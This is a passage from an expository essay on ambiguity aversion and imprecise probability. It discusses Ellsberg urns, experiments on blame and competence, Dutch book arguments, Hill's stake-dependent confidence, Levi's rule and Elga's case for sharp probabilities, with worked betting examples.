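For a single draw, all three urns give a one-half chance of winning. For two draws, they all pay $100 on average, but if the balls are all one colour, the second draw always repeats the first, so the bet pays either $200 or nothing. A risk-averse bettor therefore prefers the 50–50 urn, even when assigning a single probability to every outcome. But if all mixtures are equally likely, even a very risk-averse bettor should prefer the unknown urn to a known one with 42 winning balls, because it has a smaller chance of paying nothing and a larger chance of paying $200.

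With square-root utility, the size of the prize does not affect the ranking. The switch occurs only if the bettor becomes proportionally more cautious as sums grow. Suppose the utility of winning x euros is 1 − exp(−x/400), and the bettor draws twice from one of the urns in the running example, with 30 or 80 winning balls in the vague one. The vague urn gives 1.1 wins on average and the precise one gives 1, but the chance of losing both draws is 0.265 with the vague urn and 0.25 with the precise one. The bettor prefers the vague urn for prizes up to about 815 euros per draw and the precise one above that.

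Dividing the money among more draws makes the bettor switch at a smaller total prize, about 660 euros with very many small draws compared with 1,630 with two. With very many draws, the share of wins is almost exactly the share of winning balls, so the bettor receives about 30% or 80% of the total prize. The calculation is then the same as for the smooth model with an exponential φ. Ordinary risk aversion over many linked bets can therefore produce the same choices as a dislike of vagueness that grows with the stake.

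A single bet isn't linked to any other, and a bettor who understands this should follow the best guess. Halevy and Feltkamp explain Ellsberg's problem by proposing that people are used to linked risks and apply the same rule to isolated ones. When the best guesses are equal, even a small suspicion that more draws will follow is enough to break the tie.

Oechssler and Roomets gave each subject one decision, so it could not be linked to any other bet in the experiment, and most subjects were still averse to ambiguity. Experimenters who ask for many decisions can prevent such links by paying for only one, drawn at random, as Bouchouicha and colleagues did. But *Randomize at your own Risk* discusses theoretical arguments that this method can hide ambiguity aversion. A subject who bets on an event in one decision and against it in another has already hedged.

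Halevy and Feltkamp propose a test that does not depend on how experimenters pay. A coin toss determines whether a third urn holds only red balls or only black ones. The chance of drawing either color on a single draw is known to be one half, so a maxmin bettor values this urn and the 50–50 urn equally. A risk-averse person who thinks in terms of linked bets likes it less than the 50–50 urn and no more than the unknown one. Halevy and Feltkamp report that Halevy ran this test and found strong support for both patterns, in different people.

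Later experiments by Aydogan, Berger and Bosetti support the explanation that people dislike unknown odds. Sophisticated subjects were still ambiguity averse, but their ambiguity aversion was not closely linked to their attitude to two-stage bets with known odds. The linked-bets explanation predicts a close link.

### Blame, credit and competence

Heath and Tversky argue that people count credit and blame, along with money, among the consequences of a bet. A person who loses at known odds can call it bad luck, but someone who loses on the unknown urn may look foolish for having chosen it.

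Suppose that utility equals money and that losing the vague bet brings blame as bad as losing B euros. In the running example, the vague bet is then worth 0.55x − 0.45B and the precise bet 0.5x, so the vague bet is better if B is less than a ninth of the prize x. This threshold is 1.11 euros for a prize of 10 and 111 euros for a prize of 1,000. If nobody asks about a lost chance of 10 euros, but a lost chance of 1,000 leads to an awkward conversation that the bettor would pay 150 euros to avoid, the bettor chooses the vague bet for the small prize and the precise bet for the large one. Blame has to rise faster than the prize for this switch to happen.

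There is good evidence that other people's opinions matter at a fixed stake. Curley, Yates and Abrams (1986), in *Psychological sources of ambiguity avoidance*, tested six explanations of ambiguity aversion in five experiments. Only one affected choices between lotteries. It holds that people expect others to judge their decision, so they choose the option that is easiest to justify. Yiu (2022), in *Curley, Yates & Abram, 1986*, repeated and extended this work with 804 Americans online. The results supported this explanation, but also anticipated regret and a suspicion that the vague option is biased against the chooser.

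Trautmann, Vieider and Wakker (2008), in *Causes of ambiguity aversion*, found a way to stop the audience from judging the bettor. The prizes were two DVDs, *About a Boy* and *Catch Me if You Can*. Students on average liked the films about equally, but most individuals preferred one. Each student assigned a cross to one film and a circle to the other, then drew a card from one of two stacks and threw a die. Cards in one stack assigned three of the six numbers to each symbol, while the split on cards in the other was unknown. Every student won a DVD, but if students kept their preferences private, no one else knew whether they had won the film they preferred.

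| Students choosing the known odds | Same price | Unknown odds 50 cents cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| Told the experimenter which film they wanted | 65% | 43% |
| Kept it private | 33% | 17% |

The aversion to unknown odds disappeared when students kept their preference private. Suspicion is unlikely to explain the difference, because the experimenter had nothing to gain from either film and students assigned the symbols themselves. In 26 of 40 cases, students who kept their preference private and chose the unknown odds said afterwards that they had got the film they wanted, more than expected by chance. This suggests that some were embarrassed to have lost.

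In a separate experiment with imaginary money, Trautmann and colleagues asked some students for their name and email address, in case a researcher wanted them to explain their choice. Of those students, 79% chose a known chance of 15 euros over an unknown chance of 16 euros, compared with 50% of the others.

Neither of these experiments varied the stake, and the experiments that did used money. When the prize is money, everyone can see who has won, so people cannot avoid blame by keeping their preferences private. To test whether blame produces the switch, an experimenter would need a pair of cheap prizes, such as two films, and a pair of expensive ones, such as two holidays, and people would have to differ over which prize in each pair they prefer.

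Heath and Tversky's own experiments concern how feeling competent can make people prefer vague odds. They asked 12 students who knew about politics but not football, and 11 who knew about football but not politics, to predict results in both fields and say how confident they were. Each student then ranked bets on a prediction from each field and on a lottery, all with the same stated chance of winning. They preferred betting in their strong field to betting on the lottery, and preferred the lottery to betting in their weak field. The odds were vague in both fields, so vagueness alone cannot explain why the lottery ranked between them.

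This preference made the students win less often. Because they were overconfident, bets in their strong field won 60% of the time, compared with 69% for the lotteries. In another experiment, subjects valued bets on familiar facts, such as the distance from New York to San Francisco, at $7.12 on average, and bets on unfamiliar ones at $5.96. The experiment included bets on each fact and on its opposite, so higher probabilities for the familiar facts could not explain the gap.

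Competence could produce the switch if the pleasure of being right does not grow with the prize. Suppose someone thinks they have a 0.48 chance of winning a vague bet in their own field, and winning it brings satisfaction worth 2 euros. For a prize of 10 euros, the vague bet is worth 0.48 × 12 = 5.76 euros, and a bet with a known chance of one half is worth 5 euros. For a prize of 1,000 euros, the vague bet is worth about 481 euros and the known bet is worth 500. The bettor prefers the vague bet for prizes below 48 euros and the known bet for prizes above that.

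Offering people bets in a strong and a weak field at several prizes would test whether satisfaction explains the switch. If it does, they should switch from betting on their strong field to choosing the lottery as the prize grows, but in their weak field, where they have little satisfaction to lose, they should prefer the lottery at every prize. Heath and Tversky did not vary the prize in this way.

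## Whether it is rational to let the stakes matter

Suppose that none of the explanations in the last section applies, and a bettor still takes the vague bet for 10 euros and the precise one for 1,000. Decision theorists often judge such a habit by whether it can leave a person worse off whatever happens. This habit can, if the person treats each of several bets on one draw as if it were the only one. It is harder to settle whether a more careful person can keep the habit and avoid the harm.

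### The Dutch book argument

A Dutch book is a set of bets that together lose money however things turn out. Frank Ramsey in 1926 and Bruno de Finetti in 1937 used the idea to argue that a rational person's degrees of belief obey the laws of probability. The argument has five premises:

1. For any event and any sum, a person can name one price at which they would be equally willing to buy or sell a bet that pays the sum if the event happens.
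2. That price is the same fraction of the sum, however large the sum is. This is stakes independence.
3. Someone who is willing to make each of several bets separately is willing to make them all together.
4. If the fractions break the laws of probability, some set of bets at the person's own prices loses money for certain.
5. It is irrational to accept such a set of bets.

If we take the fractions as degrees of belief, a rational person's degrees of belief must be probabilities. The fourth premise is a theorem. Defenders of vague probabilities usually accept the fifth premise too, but dispute the assumption of a single price and sometimes that of stakes independence.

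Suppose someone who dislikes vagueness values a $100 bet on red from Ellsberg's unknown urn at $45, and a $100 bet on black at the same amount. If they will also sell at those prices, a bookmaker can buy both bets from them for $90. One of the two colours must come up, so the person pays out $100 and loses $10 for certain. This loss depends on the person using a single price for both buying and selling.

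### Two prices for one bet

People need not sell a bet for the price at which they would buy it. Someone who would pay at most $45 for the bet on red may want at least $55 to sell it. The seller receives $55 and pays out $100 if the ball is red, so they gain $55 on black and lose $45 on red. Buying the bet on black for $45 has the same results. The lowest selling price for red is therefore $100 minus the highest buying price for black, and it equals the highest buying price for red only if the buying prices for red and black add up to $100. Here they add up to $90, so at any price between $45 and $55 this person will not bet for or against red.

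In an example of Hill's with larger sums, an urn holds 100 black and white balls, at least 10 of them black and at least 20 white. A person who knows only this may pay up to $0.1 million for a bet that pays $1 million on black, and refuse to sell the same bet for less than $0.8 million. The buying price reflects the lower probability of black, 0.1, and the selling price its upper probability, 0.8. Hill sees no reason why rationality should require a price in between at which the person would both buy and sell.

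Cedric Smith in 1961 and Peter Walley in 1991 developed this way of betting, which also protects a person from Dutch books. Suppose the true chance of black is 0.4, or any other probability in the person's set. Then buying at 0.1 and selling at 0.8 both make money on average, and so does any collection of such deals. A collection that always lost money would lose money on average at every probability, so the person would never accept one.

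### Prices that change with the sum

Smith and Walley's bettors still satisfy stakes independence. If they pay at most $100,000 for a chance of $1 million, they pay at most 10 cents for the same chance of $1. Hill thinks a reasonable person might pay much more than 10 cents. In a later version of the example, *Confidence in Belief, Weight of Evidence and Uncertainty Reporting* (Hill 2019) adds that the person has seen two draws from the urn, one of them black. Two draws are weak evidence for a chance near one half, but they may be enough for a bet of $1 and not for one of $10 million.

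Hill therefore weakens the requirement. A person who accepts some fraction of a large sum as a buying or selling price for a bet on that sum must also accept the same fraction of a smaller one, but not the other way round. In the running example, where the range is 0.55 ± 0.25 × x/1,000, this gives the following prices for the vague bet.

| Prize in euros | Highest buying price | Lowest selling price | Gap |
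|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.475 | 5.525 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 52.50 | 57.50 | 5 |
| 1,000 | 300 | 800 | 500 |

This bettor demands better odds as the sum grows, but nobody can exploit this to make them lose for certain. Every buying price is below 0.55 of the prize and every selling price is above it, so if the chance of winning is 0.55, every deal the bettor makes is a good one on average. Hill proves the general result in the same way. The sets in a confidence ranking are nested, so they share at least one probability assignment, and no collection of deals that is favourable on average under that assignment can lose for certain. The protection comes from the shared assignment, so a person whose range narrowed as the sum grew would have it too.

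Avoiding a sure loss shows only that letting the stakes matter is not self-defeating. Hill offers a positive reason for it by comparing beliefs to tools. A medium-sized hammer is right for breaking up a bookcase and a wrecking ball for demolishing a building, and it would be foolish to swap them. Similarly, it seems pedantic to demand great confidence before a trivial decision, and irresponsible to rely on a hunch when many lives depend on the result. The comparison explains why it is sensible to match confidence to the stakes in some way, but not how fast the required confidence should rise as the stakes grow.

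*Upping the Stakes and the Preface Paradox* describes another theory in which the gap between buying and selling prices widens as the sum at stake grows relative to the evidence. The preface paradox concerns an author who believes every statement in their book but also believes that the book contains a mistake. In this theory, a single bet on all the statements involves a larger stake than the separate bets combined, and a person can coherently be certain of something when the stakes are low and less than certain of it when they are high.

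A person might instead give up stakes independence and keep a single price for each bet. Hill notes that the philosopher Brad Armendt considered this option in 2010. Suppose the bettor will buy or sell the vague bet for 55 euros when the prize is 100, and for 450 euros when it is 1,000. A bookmaker sells them ten 100-euro bets on one draw for 550 euros, then buys from them a 1,000-euro bet on the same draw for 450. The payouts cancel whether or not the ball wins, so the bettor loses 100 euros either way. Hill's results imply that people with one price for each bet are safe from Dutch books only if their prices come from a single probability assignment, which makes the price of a given bet the same fraction of the prize at every stake.

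In *Pragmatic Interests and Imprecise Belief*, Armendt asks whether the stakes can affect belief itself. In Armendt's example, a student asks you which section of a paper by Ramsey mentions yellow toadstools, and you answer after a moment's thought. Then a radio station rings and offers you an expensive holiday for answering the same question, and you begin to wonder. Your belief may have weakened because more depends on it, or you may believe what you did before and be more careful about acting on it. Hill's model describes the second case, in which your beliefs are the same whatever the prize. Someone can therefore defend the switch without claiming that a large prize is evidence about what is in an urn.

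### A large bet made of small ones

The third premise of the Dutch book argument, often called the package principle, is harder to accept when several bets are on the same event. In *Stake-Invariant Belief*, Armendt (2007) recalls the usual objections to it: a hen and a rooster may be worth more together than separately, and a coat and a sweater less. He then points out that two bets on the same event amount to one bet at a higher stake. Anyone who gives up stakes independence must therefore also give up the package principle, because a large bet can always be split into smaller ones.

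Hill's theory has a restricted version of the principle, under which people combine bets only when they price them at the same level of stakes. The bettor in the table would pay up to 525 euros for ten separate 100-euro vague bets on one draw, but at most 300 euros for a single 1,000-euro bet with the same total payoff. This isn't a sure loss, and the prices are still favourable if the chance is 0.55, but it is odd to value the same payoff at two different prices. Ramsey thought it absurd for choices to depend on how the options are presented, and saw the sure loss as a sign of that inconsistency.

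The oddity becomes expensive for a bettor who compares whole bets by the maxmin rule. Suppose this bettor holds ten precise bets, each paying 100 euros on the same draw from the precise urn. A dealer offers to swap them, one at a time, for 100-euro bets on a single draw from the vague urn. With 100 euros at stake, the bettor values the vague bet at 52.50 euros and the precise one at 50, so he or she will pay up to 2.50 euros for each swap, or 25 euros for all ten.

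The bettor now holds what amounts to one vague bet for 1,000 euros. The dealer offers to exchange it for a precise bet for 1,000 euros. At this stake the bettor values the vague bet at 300 euros and the precise one at 500, and so pays up to 200 euros for the exchange. The bettor ends with the same chance of 1,000 euros as at the beginning, but is up to 225 euros poorer.

Hill's proof does not rule this out, because it is about people who price each deal as a new commitment. Such a person would want at least 800 euros to sell the vague bet that pays 1,000. The maxmin bettor in the example values the bet they hold by its own worst case, so they treat it as worth only 300 euros when giving it up.

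The problem also arises outside Hill's model, for anyone who switches from the vague bet to the precise one as the stakes rise and considers each bet in isolation. Under the smooth model with the exponential φ used earlier, the vague bet is worth about 51.90 euros for a prize of 100 and 369 euros for a prize of 1,000. That bettor will pay up to 19 euros for the ten swaps and up to 131 euros to reverse them. A maxmin bettor with a fixed set of probabilities is safe from this particular sequence because they choose the same urn at both sums.

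The unanimity rule avoids the loss. The bettor makes the ten swaps because, at a price below 2.50 euros, swapping is better at every chance from 0.525 to 0.575. They would pay to reverse the swaps only if the precise bet were better at every chance between 0.3 and 0.8, and it is not better at 0.55. The set contains 0.55 at every stake, so each trade the bettor prefers must be an improvement at a chance of 0.55. A series of such trades cannot leave them with the original bets and less money.

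The unanimity rule prevents people from trading in a circle, but the dealer can still influence where they stop by choosing how to present the offers. Someone with 1,000 euros on the precise urn who gets a single offer to move all of it to the vague urn has no preference, and may well keep what they have. If the same offer comes in ten pieces, they accept every piece.

### Counting everything at once

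The maxmin bettor can reply that the dealer has disguised the stakes. Ten bets of 100 euros on one draw put 1,000 euros at risk, so the bettor should use the range from 0.3 to 0.8 from the first offer. Each swap would then lower the worst case of the whole collection by 20 euros, and the bettor would refuse them all.

If the stake means everything a person has at risk, however, the reply no longer lets choices change with the size of the prize, which is the behaviour it is meant to defend. Most people have more than 1,000 euros at risk in a job, a house or a pension. They would therefore use the wide range for every bet, even one for 10 euros, and choose the precise bet at both prizes. Ellsberg's bettor, who is supposed to act on a best guess when betting pennies, could never do so.

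It is better to add up only the bets that depend on the same uncertain matter. Suppose the bettor's range depends on the total prize money on the vague urn. Moving one 100-euro bet to that urn raises the collection's worst-case expected value from 500 euros to 502.50, and moving a second lowers it back to 500. The bettor therefore makes one swap, declines the rest and has no reason to pay to undo the first. A person with no other bets on the urn still takes the vague bet when the prize is 10 euros and the precise one when it is 1,000.

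The drawback is that the bettor must remember earlier bets on the urn, foresee later ones, and accept that an offer that is fair today may be poor tomorrow because of the bets they already hold. They must also decide which bets belong together. Two bets on one draw obviously do, but shares in two banks, or harvests on two farms in the same valley, are less clear. These difficulties are real, but anyone who manages several linked risks with known odds faces similar ones. I think most casual bettors fail to meet this requirement for the switch, but that is no reason to think nobody can meet it.

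### Levi's rule

The maxmin rule can also seem too cautious, since every choice depends only on the worst case. The philosopher Isaac Levi proposed a rule that gives the worst case less influence. A person first keeps only the options that have the highest expected utility under at least one probability in their set. If several remain, the person may apply a further test that reflects their values, such as security, which favours the option whose worst outcome is least bad.

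An example from Gärdenfors and Sahlin shows how this differs from the maxmin rule. The probability of state 1 lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and the payoffs are in utility.

| Option | State 1 | State 2 | Expected utility at 0.4 | At 0.5 | At 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on state 2 | −10 | 12 | 3.2 | 1 | −1.2 |
| Bet on state 1 | 11 | −9 | −1 | 1 | 3 |
| No bet | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under the maxmin rule, the person makes no bet, because each bet has a negative expected utility at some probability in the range. Levi's rule excludes not betting because it is never the best option. Whatever the probability of state 1, at least one of the bets has an expected utility of 1 or more. Both bets remain, and the person chooses the bet on state 1 on grounds of security, because it can lose 9 instead of 10.

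Levi's rule has the awkward consequence that adding an option the person rejects can change their choice. If they can only bet on state 1 or not bet, each option is best for some probability in the range, and they don't bet because that is more secure. If they can also bet on state 2, they bet on state 1. Defenders can answer that the extra option is informative because it guarantees that some bet is worth making, but the person still does not know which one.

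Levi's rule alone does not make choices depend on the stake, because multiplying all the payoffs by 100 changes neither which options survive nor which is most secure. The switch occurs only if the set of probabilities grows with the prize, as in Hill's model. With a prize of 10 euros, every chance in the bettor's range is above 0.5, so only the vague bet survives. With a prize of 1,000 euros, both bets survive. The worst outcome of each is to win nothing, so they are equally secure in payoffs. But if the bettor measures security by the lowest expected utility, the precise bet is more secure, with 500 euros against 300 for the vague bet.

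### Refusing a sure gain

Having separate buying and selling prices keeps people from accepting a sure loss, but they may still refuse a sure gain. In Hill's urn, someone may refuse to pay $0.15 million for a bet that pays $1 million on black and refuse to pay $0.25 million for one that pays $1 million on white. Together the bets cost $0.4 million and always pay $1 million.

Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, builds a case for precise probabilities on this weakness. He considers a person who cares only about money and knows in advance that two offers about some claim H will come in quick succession:

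| Bet | If H is true | If H is false |
|---|---|---|
| A | lose $10 | win $15 |
| B | win $15 | lose $10 |

Accepting both bets brings $5 for certain, so rejecting both cannot be sensible. Someone with a precise probability for H never rejects both, because bet A is favourable if that probability is below 0.6 and bet B is favourable if it is above 0.4. But someone whose probability for H ranges from 0.1 to 0.8 may find neither bet clearly favourable, because bet A could be worth as little as −$5 on average and bet B as little as −$7.50. Elga concludes that a perfectly rational person has precise probabilities, although two rational people with the same evidence might have different ones.

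A defender of vague probabilities could add a rule against rejecting both bets, and Elga considers several. Under one rule, people always bet as if their probability were the midpoint of their range. But evidence too thin to justify a probability of exactly 0.45 is also too thin to justify paying exactly $45 for a $100 bet. Under another, rejecting bet A narrows the person's range to between 0.6 and 0.8, so that they accept bet B. But rejecting a bet is no more evidence about its outcome than putting on a poncho is evidence of rain, and someone unsure about the weather shouldn't become confident of rain by putting one on.

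The person could instead plan to accept bet B after rejecting bet A. Elga compares a case in which Sally has rejected bet A with one in which nobody offered it to her. Sally cares only about money, and bet B has the same possible gains and losses in both cases, so Elga thinks reason cannot require her to accept bet B in one case and not in the other. He raises the same objection to judging the sequence of choices as a whole. Some philosophers reply that people who keep to their plans do better over time, and that this is a reason to keep to them.

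A maxmin bettor can avoid this problem more simply, without planning against later preferences. If they already hold bet A, adding bet B turns a possible average loss of $5 into a certain gain of $5, so they will accept it. If they have rejected bet A, they will reject bet B too and end with nothing. Foreseeing this, they accept bet A and collect the $5. They would refuse bet B in both of Sally's situations, and so treat them alike, but they never reject bet A. This method again counts linked bets together, and it requires knowing in advance that bet B will be offered, as in Elga's example. It does not help under the unanimity rule, which leaves bet B optional whether or not the person has accepted bet A, so they may still reject both.

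Elga's argument applies to vague probabilities at any stake, but a range that depends on the stake changes how large a sure gain a person can refuse. That gain is at most the gap between their buying and selling prices, which in the running example is 5 cents for a prize of 10 euros and 500 euros for a prize of 1,000. Letting the stakes matter therefore makes the fault negligible for small bets but leaves it serious for large ones.

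The smooth model shows that precise beliefs would not by themselves prevent the switch. Suppose someone thinks that H has a chance of either 0.3 or 0.8, equally likely, and follows that model with the exponential φ and utility equal to dollars. They accept both of Elga's bets at the original stakes. If the sums are 100 times larger, they reject both when considering each alone, and so give up a sure $500.

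Hill asks why someone who can form precise weights doesn't combine them into one probability and use that. A person who treats a 20% chance of a 50% chance as different from a 10% chance seems to have failed to multiply. Massimo Marinacci replies that people may reasonably feel differently about the randomness in a process and about their own ignorance of how it works. Hill answers that if φ expresses how little confidence people have in their estimates, it describes a belief as well as a taste, and the model no longer cleanly separates the two, which was one of its attractions.

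Others reject Elga's conclusion directly. Levi had already accepted, in a similar case, that a rational person may reject both bets, because nothing obliges them to use the same probability from their set in both decisions. Elga admits he has no further argument against someone who finds this acceptable. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, argue that Elga's assumptions are too strong and that people with vague probabilities can make reasonable sequences of choices. *Subjective Probabilities Need Not be Sharp* notes that precise probabilities have their own serious difficulties with agnosticism, which helped make the alternatives popular.

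Hill accepts that every departure from expected utility faces some argument about sequences of choices, but he thinks the bigger problem is that precise probabilities cannot reflect how well founded an estimate is. Whether he is right depends partly on how often real decisions resemble Elga's example. People can easily notice the sure gain when an opponent offers both sides of a bet in quick succession, with full notice. When related decisions are years apart, nobody announces them in advance, and the bettor who counts linked bets together has much less to go on.
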